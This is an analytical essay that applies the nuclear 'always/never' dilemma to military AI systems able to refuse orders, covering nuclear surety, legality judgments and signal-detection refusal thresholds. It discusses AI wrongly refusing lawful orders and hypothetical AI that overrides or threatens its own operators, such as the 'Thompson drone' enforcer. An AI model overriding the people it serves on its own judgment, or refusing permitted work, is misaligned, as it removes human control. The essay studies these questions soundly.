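# The always/never dilemma applied to AI that can refuse military orders

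## What "always" and "never" mean, and what changes when a machine can refuse

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A government that relies on these weapons for deterrence needs them always to work when the proper authority orders their use and never to work otherwise, but many steps that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can refuse military orders raise a similar problem, because they can refuse a lawful order or carry out an unlawful one. If engineers make a system more likely to refuse, they prevent some unlawful acts, but the system will also refuse more lawful orders unless it gets better at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones.

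Peter Feaver, who studies civil-military relations at Duke University, named the dilemma. His *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces American policy on the custody of nuclear weapons from 1945 onwards. A year later, the political scientist Scott Sagan took up the phrase in *The Limits of Safety*. Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the military commands for the impossible. The commands had to be able to destroy a great variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic attack, while never having a serious accident or letting anyone use a weapon without authority. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage.

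### Why the two demands conflict

Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explained the reasoning to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The "always" requirement comes from deterrence. An adversary who believes that a first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis. The arsenal must therefore remain usable even with very little time to decide and even after a devastating attack. Feaver warns that the system might otherwise "fail impotent", meaning that a valid order would have no effect.

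The standard is "never", rather than a low rate of accidents, because a single nuclear detonation could start an escalation that threatened civilisation. American warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless they detect the spin and change of altitude of a real flight. Locks and codes guard against thieves and false orders.

Feaver's example of a measure that helps one side of the dilemma and harms the other is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. According to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, President Eisenhower gave such an authorisation in 1957, and between his administration and Gerald Ford's up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch. An enemy could then no longer disarm the country by killing the president or cutting communications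 with the forces. But commanders cannot use this authority when the president is unreachable if the weapon needs a code from the president, so they must hold everything that a valid launch order requires. A commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command. Only the commander's integrity prevents this, so Feaver and Geers judge that pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of "never". Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, adds that states make a crisis more dangerous if, early on, they give lower commanders the ability to launch.

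"There is no single optimal solution," Feaver told the senators. The right balance depends on the strategic situation and on technology, and both change, so governments have to keep managing the problem. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) examined all nine nuclear-armed states and found that each had struck a slightly different balance at different times, depending on how urgent a fast response seemed, domestic politics, and civil-military relations.

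Some reforms avoid the trade-off between "always" and "never". Feaver recommended spending on missile defences and better communications because they give the president more time, which lets people catch mistakes. Feaver also warned that tight control can defeat itself, because subordinates find ways around rules that keep them from doing their jobs, and their superiors may not know. Rules meant to strengthen "never" can therefore fail in practice.

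### From launch orders to orders given to an AI system

In the nuclear setting, "never" mostly meant no accidents and no launch without authority. People had to judge whether an authentic order was also legal. Feaver asked whether the chain of command would recognise an authenticated order as legal, given how thoroughly the military trains its members to refuse illegal ones. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime, though they expect that troops would obey in the vast majority of cases. Refusal on legal grounds was already part of nuclear command, but only people could refuse. An AI system that can refuse responds to the content of the order, whereas a lock responds to a code whatever the reason for the launch, so some of the judgment officers used to exercise moves into the equipment.

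Here, refusal means that a system declines to carry out an order because of the order's content. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the order was lawful and whether the system obeyed.

| | The system obeys | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The order is lawful | Correct obedience | Wrongful refusal |
| The order is unlawful | Wrongful compliance | Correct refusal |

A system fails at "always" when it wrongfully refuses an order, and at "never" when it wrongfully complies. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the international law scholars Grimal and Pollard argue that a military AI should reject some orders that comply with the law of war, for example when the commander acts out of revenge or when the order breaks the force's own rules of engagement. They would count such a refusal as a success, but in the table it is a wrongful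 refusal because the order was lawful. A military that wanted such refusals would need a standard other than legality.

Arthur Holland Michel raises a more basic objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*. A person whose weapon blocks an unlawful attack has not chosen to follow the law and, in Holland Michel's view, has lost some of the capacity to do so, which makes it harder to meet the standards for lawful use of autonomous weapons. Holland Michel grants that the practical consequences might look the same as those of deliberate compliance, so the objection is more about who is responsible for an outcome than about which of the four outcomes occurs.

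Feaver's reasons for the two demands are weaker outside the nuclear setting. A language model that refuses one request for a target list does not tempt a rival into a first strike, and one unlawful air strike, however terrible for its victims, is unlikely to end civilisation. There are also far more orders. American nuclear forces have prepared for decades for a war they have never fought, whereas *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, with AI tools helping to generate and prioritise them. If a system that could refuse orders had vetted each of those strikes and erred once in a hundred, it would have made about 130 errors. At that volume nobody can expect a literal "always" or "never", but a military can choose, within the limits of the technology, how often each kind of error happens.

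### Which systems can refuse

Grimal and Pollard give the land mine as an example of a weapon that acts without further human involvement but cannot refuse, since pressure on the plate sets it off no matter who is standing there. To refuse, a system must be able to assess an instruction against some other standard. At least three kinds of military system can do this or may soon be able to.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, already refuse some military requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT, when asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, replies that it "can't provide a prioritization scheme". A military planner might get the same answer to a request for a strike plan or a summary of enemy tactics. Models also refuse plainly unlawful requests. *The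 Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which most of the eight models tested refused more than 90 per cent of 322 prompts seeking help to violate the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians.

An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action, could refuse by aborting. Holland Michel gives the example of a weapon ordered to destroy a target that turns out to be near many civilians. Grimal and Pollard imagine a milder case in a crewed fighter aircraft. The pilot decides to fire, but the aircraft's system holds the missile back because it has information that bad weather or a navigational error has kept from the pilot, perhaps that debris would fall on troops below.

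Decision aids, the least visible case, help staff to select, identify, prioritise and validate targets while a human approves the attack. Shoker and Dorsey report that language models did some of this work in Iran. Such a tool could decline to validate a target or leave it off the list. The commander could still order the strike, so the refusal would remove only a recommendation. In practice, this may differ little from removing the ability to attack. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza, and at that pace few people will look for a target that the software has left out.

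### What does not count as a refusal

A system can fail to carry out an order for reasons unrelated to the order itself. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) distinguish deliberate non-compliance from malfunction. They count as deliberate a household robot that declines to fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty, though they add that such a machine does not really have a choice. By the definition above, this robot is not refusing, because the obstacle is its battery rather than what the order asks for. A robot taxi that declines to make an illegal U-turn is refusing, because it could have turned. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a responsible refusal must come with reasons, so that the user can judge whether to challenge it.

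The boundary is harder to find with language models. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sorts unanswered military questions into four categories. The model may decline on grounds of safety or policy, deflect by changing the subject or replying generically, lack the information, or return a blank, which the researchers attribute to a separate filter running alongside the model. Only the first is an open refusal, but an officer who gets a vague non-answer is no better off and may take longer to notice that the question went unanswered. The filter also matters because a supplier can remove it much more easily than it can change the model's own behaviour.

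Deferral means passing a doubtful order to a person instead of obeying or refusing it. Grimal and Pollard's mildest form of refusal is close to this. The system reports what it has found, and the person who gave the order may give a similar one again. In their firmer versions the system rejects the order outright, and in the firmest it also blocks similar orders afterwards. Deferral can avoid both of the dilemma's errors, but it takes time and a working connection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may have to act without communications, or faster than a commander can intervene. If the system waits for an answer in those conditions, it has in effect refused the order.

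Designers must also decide who may overrule a refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal made on legal grounds, provided the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it, but not where compliance endangers other people nearby. That division suits taxis and nursing robots, but it would need changes for war, because lawful attacks also endanger people.

Contractual limits are separate from a model's ability to refuse, because a contract binds the customer and the model may still carry out a request that breaches it. In the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, Anthropic wanted contractual bans on the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Intercept found a clause about the models' own behavior in a Pentagon document on a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The clause described versions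 for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the signed contract has no such wording.

The military version of a model may not behave as the public version does. In its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act, Anthropic compares Claude's refusal of certain requests to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that this constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense.

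### Two errors and two questions

Suppose an air-defence crew gives a lawful order to intercept a missile heading for a city, and the system wrongly refuses because it mistakes the missile for an airliner. The missile hits the city. A related fear surfaced in the dispute with Anthropic. An official told reporters that when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about an attack that left minutes or seconds to decide, he answered that the military could call the company and work it out. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. Most wrongful refusals will be less dramatic, but they can still matter. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military questions, refusals were rare and tended to fall on high-stakes matters such as when forces may open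 fire and how they must treat detainees.

Grimal and Pollard describe a case of wrongful compliance in which a humanoid combat robot receives an order to obtain information about a coming attack "by any means necessary". If the robot treats those words as permission and tortures a prisoner, it has carried out an unlawful order. They hold that the robot must refuse, as a human soldier must, even if its own government's military doctrine has come to allow such methods.

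People suffer both when a model wrongly refuses an order and when it wrongly complies, so a general preference for caution does not settle how it should treat a doubtful order. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, write that a model "must not refuse to answer" a legitimate query, which is the "always" demand in nearly pure form. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which is the "never" demand. Setting a refusal threshold between the two requires deciding how many wrongful refusals would be as bad as one wrongful compliance.

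The other question is who sets the balance. Feaver and Geers describe the nuclear problem as a trilemma, whose third demand, besides "always" and "never", is that elected civilians control the weapons more closely than any conventional weapon requires. With a commercial language model, the company that trained it first decides how readily it refuses. The government that buys the model may want a different setting, and the law may require one that neither would have chosen.

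## Checking that an order is authentic versus judging that it is lawful

The controls on American nuclear weapons prevent a detonation unless the weapon is in the physical conditions of a real attack and the order to use it came from the president. None of these controls tests whether the order is legal. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders has to judge legality, and its designers can copy little from nuclear engineering for that task.

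### What the nuclear controls test

Nuclear surety is the engineering, procedures and personnel rules that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure, reliable and under control. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* describes the American controls.

Only the president can order a nuclear strike. The order goes out as a coded message, and the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. According to Grimal and Pollard, two people verify the order at every stage of the chain of command. Two people must also be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

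Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

Inside the warhead, designers also surround the parts that cause the detonation with a barrier against stray electricity, such as lightning. Arming signals can pass the barrier only through switches called stronglinks, and a typical weapon has two. One lets the signals through when it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, which a person has to enter because the pattern is not stored in the weapon. The other needs a different pattern, which often comes from the warhead's flight sensors, known as environmental sensing devices. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. The weapon also contains weaklinks, components that it needs to detonate but that fail in heat or shock well before the stronglinks do, so a fierce fire should leave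 it inert.

Engineers arrived at this design after accidents showed that simpler devices could be triggered unintentionally. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs came down by parachute. A bomb that falls from an aircraft by accident goes through much the same motion as one dropped on purpose. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. Other bombs had flown with that switch in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error.

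### One in a billion and one in ten

For years the government had no settled standard for how safe nuclear weapons had to be. One early study proposed limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs, on the assumption that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set much stricter criteria that largely still apply. The table lists them with a reliability figure from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, an account of a talk by Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, where engineers assess the weapons.

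| Failure | Highest chance allowed | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Premature detonation in normal conditions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | weapon lifetime |
| Premature detonation in an accident | 1 in 1,000,000 | accident |
| Nuclear yield when the high explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1,000,000 | such event |
| Failure to work as designed | often 1 in 10, or lower | weapon used |

In normal conditions, the permitted chance of a dud can be a hundred million times the permitted chance of a spontaneous explosion. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one figure applies to a single use and the other to a weapon's whole life. But a large imbalance makes sense, because planners can make up for duds by assigning a second weapon to the target. If two weapons each work nine times in ten and fail independently, the chance that neither works is one in a hundred. A second weapon cannot undo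 an accidental explosion, and it slightly increases the risk of one.

The figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. Every year, Sandia takes about 13 weapons of each type, removes the nuclear parts and tests what remains. If a tenth of the weapons share a defect, two years of these tests will miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. But testing so few weapons cannot confirm odds of one in a billion. Weaver recounts that Sandia's safety engineers had too few accidents for any statistics, and that they were shocked by what they found when they studied how components behaved in fires and crashes. They stopped relying on calculated odds alone and turned to designs whose safety follows from physical principles, such as the barrier and the weaklinks.

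All three safety criteria concern accidents, and the main two apply only until the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. None of them sets a number for the chance that a president gives an unlawful order and the forces carry it out.

### An authentic order that is unlawful

Suppose a president orders a strike on a city with no military target. The codes are correct, the crews confirm them, the missile follows its proper path and the stronglinks open. Every control has worked, and the strike is a war crime. The crews have made an authorization check, which tests whether an order really comes from someone entitled to give it, but nobody has made a legality judgment, which determines whether the law permits an authentic order.

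In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how a launch officer could know that an order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force held that launch officers did not need to know, removed Hering from the course and eventually discharged him. That answer makes some sense from the "always" side of the dilemma. A crew underground knows little about the events behind an order, and a missile force whose crews stopped to deliberate would be a less certain deterrent. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, supposes that most people would not want the soldier in the silo to make this judgment, whatever they think of how Hering's case ended, and asks who should make it instead.

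General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, from 2011 to 2013, testified at the same Senate hearing as Feaver in November 2017. He told the senators that the military must refuse illegal orders and that nuclear weapons come under the same law of war as any other weapon. He said the head of Strategic Command and other senior leaders had to resolve any legal doubts so that the crews could have complete confidence in the order. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the printed record of the hearing, includes an exchange about an order that had skipped the usual vetting. Kehler told Senator Ron Johnson that he would have said, "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

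Four days later General John Hyten, who then held the command, was more confident. At the Halifax International Security Forum (2017) he said that if an order was illegal he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. "It's not that complicated," he added. The Intercept's *U.S. Generals Might Stop Trump From an Illegal Nuclear Strike* (2017) raised the possibility that the president, instead of asking, would dismiss the general and appoint a more compliant one.

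Wellerstein read the testimony as a sign that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with an insistent president. He thinks an informal veto may be the worst arrangement of all, because nobody can be sure in advance whether an officer will use it. It is also hard to reconcile with civilian control, since a general would be overruling an elected leader. Feaver told the same hearing that people matter most in nuclear command, followed by procedures and then devices. The American system relies almost entirely on people to judge whether an order is legal.

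Someone earlier in the process or higher in the chain of command can judge whether an order is lawful, so that the crew only has to check that it is authorized. Kehler described how lawyers take part in every step of preparing the war plans, so that if sensors detect an incoming attack, the president and commanders work from a playbook that has already had legal review. Wellerstein discusses a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman that a launch order should be valid only if the attorney general confirms that it is lawful.

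A military could treat an AI system the same way, by having lawyers approve a list of targets and building the system to reject any target not on it. Engineers could verify such a system thoroughly. But the list would go out of date, and a warehouse that was empty when the lawyers approved it might be full of refugees a week later.

### How far the analogy carries

A lock works because the right code exists before anyone sends it. The device only has to compare two strings, and nobody can reasonably dispute the result, whereas people often disagree about whether an order is lawful. An attack is disproportionate if the civilian harm its planners expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate, and there is no common unit for measuring the two. Wellerstein calls the law of war "notoriously open to local interpretation" and notes that the United States has had elaborate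 nuclear war plans of many sizes, which are supposed to respect that law.

Lawyers sometimes disagree even about who may give an order. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a president would need the approval of Congress to start a war with North Korea, but could act alone against an imminent attack. He added that presidents of both parties have claimed wider powers, and that the hardest question was when an attack counts as imminent. An AI that judged whether such an order was lawful would be taking a side in a constitutional dispute.

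A lock also holds everything it needs to check a code, so a false description of the target doesn't help anyone guess the code. But whether a strike is lawful depends on facts outside the order, such as who is in the building, what else would achieve the aim, and why the commander wants it destroyed. The person giving the order often supplies those facts, so someone who wants an unlawful strike can describe a clinic as a command post.

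Engineers can push both authentication errors, accepting a forged order and rejecting a genuine one, towards zero together. A guesser has one chance in a trillion of matching a random twelve-digit code, and extra digits lower that chance further. They hardly make a genuine order more likely to fail, since the sender can repeat a garbled message. The remaining failures have other causes, such as a lost connection or an insider who holds the codes. When an AI judges legality, however, some lawful and unlawful orders look alike on all the evidence available at the time. Better sensors and reasoning will reduce the number of such orders, but among those that remain, the AI can refuse fewer lawful orders only by obeying more unlawful ones.

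How often a system misjudges legality is also harder to measure. Anyone can see whether a switch closed when Sandia burned it, but testers checking a system's refusal of a strike need lawyers to tell them whether the strike was lawful, and the lawyers will disagree in the hard cases.

One part of the nuclear experience does carry over. Weaver points out that any feature that prevents accidental use can also break and leave the weapon a dud. The Army resisted sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s for that reason. Later safety improvements that engineers considered urgent took years, sometimes decades, to get approved and funded. A refusal function adds the same risk of failure, and soldiers who rely on the system in combat will probably object for the same reason.

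### The case for machines that judge legality

Grimal and Pollard give the two tasks to separate parts of their proposed machine. System 1 authenticates the order, and in a fighter aircraft the pilot's login at the start of a shift would probably be enough. System 2 then makes three legal assessments, which it keeps repeating as the situation changes: whether the target is military, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. System 3 compares the order with treaties, military manuals and the force's rules of engagement. A failure at any stage leads to a form of refusal, from a warning to a block on similar orders.

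They want the machine to work like a military lawyer, and they argue mostly from human weakness. After a career spent learning to follow orders strictly, a submarine commander cannot apply a large body of rules with the skill of a New York attorney, let alone at the speed of a computer. A machine has no job or family to fear for when it refuses an order. They also cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A system like theirs might have detected the airliner's identification signal and stopped the missile.

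The proposal is less convincing where the law is uncertain. Grimal and Pollard found that states differ widely on when a soldier should refuse, and they ran the same nuclear order through machines built to different national standards. A machine on the narrowest standard, which requires refusal only of manifestly unlawful orders, would probably let the launch proceed. A machine on the widest, which includes human dignity and the chance of success, would block almost any launch. Grimal and Pollard prefer a standard in between, but choosing one is a policy decision that a machine's legal ability cannot settle.

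They also suggest that, for a nuclear strike, the machine might have to treat the proportionality test as met if the strategic level has authorised the expected civilian deaths. The machine would then be accepting the judgment of the people it is supposed to check on the most serious question such an order raises.

Grimal and Pollard are also inconsistent about how firmly the machine should refuse. In the nuclear scenario they recommend the mildest form of refusal, a word of caution that leaves the decision to the commander, but in their conclusion the machine aborts a launch if any part of the system raises a warning. They argue that a fault in a machine that cannot authorise force does less harm than a fault in an autonomous weapon. This is true for the "never" side of the dilemma, but a fault in a machine that can abort a launch could also disable the deterrent, whereas a faulty warning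 would only cause delay.

*Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) begins with the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley attacked the Vietnamese village, where faulty intelligence had led them to expect an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot circling above, landed several times to help the villagers and confronted Calley. He then went to get people out of a bunker, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

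Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone could do what Thompson did. Their "Thompson drone" would recognise unarmed civilians and warn the troops by text or voice. They thought this impossible in 2025 but increasingly plausible. If the troops can ignore the warnings, the drone is a coach. If it reports them to headquarters for ignoring it, they have less freedom, and if it threatens to shoot, it becomes an enforcer. Probasco and Jang do not recommend an enforcer, but they recognise that Calley could have ignored a coach or had it shot down.

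Some writers doubt that a machine can make legal judgments. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* states that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, though it qualifies the claim with "(yet)". Language models can already write a proportionality analysis, but it is hard to establish whether the analysis is right.

That difficulty is much smaller in the two historical cases. The Vincennes crew needed to know that the aircraft was an airliner, and at My Lai anyone who saw that the villagers were unarmed and not resisting could tell that killing them was a crime. These are questions of fact, and better sensors can reduce both errors at once. So the case for machine refusal is strongest where the law is clear and the people giving or carrying out the order have the facts wrong or are ignoring them. It is weakest where everyone agrees on the facts but disagrees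 about how much civilian harm a target is worth.

### Whether a machine's refusal takes something from the human

Holland Michel objects that people whose weapon blocks an unlawful attack have not chosen to follow the law, even when the machine is right. On this view, they have neither obeyed the law nor broken it, but are in a third condition that has no name. Holland Michel thinks the problem grows as machines improve, because the more closely a refusal mechanism follows the law, the less the human does to comply with it.

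DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) raises a related worry when it urges leaders not to treat AI as a substitute for conscience. Shany and Shereshevsky point out in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that the law permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so a soldier is free to hold back from a lawful attack. They regard that freedom as essential to keeping war humane, and they object to autonomous weapons that use force to the full extent the law allows. A machine that can only refuse does not take this freedom away, since the commander can still decide against any attack. But commanders might use that freedom less often if staff came to treat the absence of a refusal as a reason to go ahead.

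One reply is to build a machine that advises instead of refusing. Grimal and Pollard's word of caution and Probasco and Jang's coach both leave a person to decide whether to comply with the law. Probasco and Jang add that a good coach might support the soldiers' own judgment. This approach meets the objection, but it gives up protection where it matters most, because a commander who is set on an unlawful attack will override the warning.

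Another reply is that people already prevent one another from committing crimes. Thompson was ready to stop Calley's men by force, and few would say he wronged them by taking away their chance to comply. Holland Michel could answer that Thompson was a person acting on the law, whereas when a drone prevents a crime, there may be no such person. That answer is weaker if a commander sent the drone to prevent crimes, because the commander had already chosen compliance. Probasco and Jang leave open whether agreeing to deploy with an AI overseer counts as an exercise of agency. That it does seems more plausible for the officer who makes the choice than for soldiers who have no say in it.

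Heller (2023) replies more generally that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier, who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. Calley's company was nothing like that. The villagers' interest in staying alive also surely outweighs the soldiers' interest in choosing restraint for themselves.

The objection is stronger as a prediction about officers' habits. A machine that blocks only rare and obvious atrocities takes over very little of anyone's judgment, but if it vets every target, every day, officers may see no reason to ask whether a strike is lawful. They would then be poorly prepared for the unlawful orders it wrongly lets through. Researchers could test this by giving planners a set of targets that includes some unlawful ones, with and without a refusing system, and comparing how often they catch the ones the system misses.

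## How a refusal threshold trades one error for the other

Any system that judges legality will make both errors, and its designers have to choose how often it makes each. Signal detection theory provides the mathematics for that choice. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, and psychologists and doctors later applied it to other yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour.

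### Two overlapping curves

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with a test for glaucoma. Diseased eyes usually have a higher internal pressure than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a middling reading could come from either. The doctor has to pick a cut-off and treat every eye above it as diseased. With a lower cut-off, the doctor finds more glaucoma but also alarms more healthy patients.

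Suppose a military system combines all its information about an order into a single score, which rises with signs of illegality, such as a school beside the target or a stated reason that doesn't fit the imagery. Lawful orders mostly score low and unlawful ones mostly score high. A graph of how often each score occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of order. The system refuses every order that scores above a threshold, so it wrongly refuses lawful orders above the threshold and wrongly obeys unlawful orders below it.

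The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's spread), is called d', or "d-prime", and shows how well the system discriminates. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and the system is guessing. A higher d' means less overlap, though some always remains. CREATE (2022), a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California, says the same of watch lists for air passengers. Dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any predictive score, however accurate the algorithm, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

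With a d' of 2, a system that catches half of all unlawful orders also refuses about 2 per cent of lawful ones. To catch 90 per cent it must refuse 24 per cent of lawful orders, and to catch 99 per cent it must refuse 63 per cent. Plotting these pairs for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the cut-off moves the system along the same curve, and only a change in d' moves it to a different one.

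A single accuracy figure does not show which error a system tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small language models that scored almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. They were about equally good at telling when the tool was needed, but one rarely called it even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

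To calculate d', testers therefore need both the share of unlawful orders that the system refuses (H) and the share of lawful orders that it refuses (F). The formula is d' = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Published military tests usually supply only one of these shares. FitzGerald and colleagues measured refusals of legitimate queries, on which a model that never refused would get a perfect score. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested requests that violate the law of war, on which a model that always refused would also get a perfect score. The standard safety tests that AI companies run before a release don't fill the gap because, according to Shoker and Dorsey, they leave out international law and military decision support.

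### Deriving the threshold

Let R be the cost of a wrongful refusal, K the cost of a wrongful compliance, and p the probability that a particular order is unlawful. If the system obeys, it does wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pK. If it refuses, it does wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)R. Refusing is the cheaper choice when pK is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

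p > R / (R + K).

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should refuse when an order is more likely unlawful than not. If wrongful compliance is ten times as bad as wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 1 per cent. At these lower thresholds, the system should sometimes refuse an order that is probably lawful. Similarly, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

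Elkan also shows that only the ratio of the costs affects the decision, so nobody has to express either error in money or lives. But both costs must be measured from the same baseline, and people often get this wrong. Elkan's example is a widely used German credit dataset, whose cost table lists a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, even though the bank keeps its money in both cases. The table should count the lost profit from the good customer as a benefit of approving the loan, not as a cost of refusing it. For military orders, R should be how much worse it is to refuse a lawful order than to obey it, and K how much worse it is to obey an unlawful order than to refuse it.

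### A thousand orders

Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are unlawful, the system has a d' of 2, and the cost ratio is 10. Before the system examines an order, the odds that the order is unlawful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The threshold of 1/11 corresponds to odds of 1 to 10, so the system should refuse only if the evidence multiplies the initial odds by at least 4.9. Swets and colleagues give a general formula for this figure, which here is the ratio of lawful to unlawful orders (49) divided by the cost ratio (10).

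If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the required score is 1.79 standard deviations above the average score for lawful orders. About 3.6 per cent of lawful orders score that high, so the system wrongly refuses 36. About 58 per cent of unlawful orders score that high, so it refuses 12 of the 20. The table compares this result with three others.

| d' | Cost ratio | Lawful orders refused, of 980 | Unlawful orders refused, of 20 | Share of refusals that are right |
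|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 255 | 18 | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 21 | 17 | 45% |
| 3 | 100 | 101 | 19 | 16% |

The system in the first row works well under the stated weighting of errors, although three out of four refusals are mistakes and officers who saw only the refusals would probably think it was broken. If a wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm and carrying out an unlawful order counts as ten, the system's errors add up to about 119 units. A system that never refused would carry out all 20 unlawful orders, for a total of 200 units.

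Raising the cost ratio to 100 catches six or seven more unlawful orders but adds 219 wrongful refusals, about 33 for each extra unlawful order caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends entirely on the cost ratio, which might come from something like Blackstone's ratio in criminal law or from the view that doing wrong is worse than failing to do good. Raising d' from 2 to 3 instead reduces both errors, with wrongful refusals falling from 36 to 21 and missed unlawful orders from eight to three.

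The easiest adjustments to a language model mostly move its refusal threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. All 13 refused more readily when the prompts stressed refusing unsafe requests than when they stressed answering. More explicit instructions, including what to do when in doubt, also made the models more willing to refuse. But average discriminability (d') barely changed, from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most detailed ones.

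The differences between models were far larger. Estimated d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 3.14 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.88. The ranking of the last three is unreliable because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on at most 30 requests. None of the requests was a military order, and a model that recognizes a request for bomb-making instructions may do much worse at judging a strike order whose legality depends on who is inside a building.

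Dong and colleagues found the same separation with a different method. They asked models whether a tool suited a situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room or a wet one. Altering the models' internal activity could make them readier to act with no significant change in d', while training on correct answers improved discrimination. A military customer that wants fewer refusals can easily get them with a new prompt, but it will usually also get more wrongful compliance. It needs a better model, better training or better information about targets to reduce both errors.

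They also found that the models responded to whether the evidence favoured acting, but hardly at all to how strongly. The threshold rule, however, assumes a graded probability. If a model's judgment is closer to yes-or-no, its operators may be unable to move its threshold smoothly from 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

### Passing doubtful orders to a person

A system that can defer has a third choice besides obeying and refusing. The standard rule for when to defer comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form, in which a machine should hand a case over when the expected loss from its own best answer exceeds the loss from handing over.

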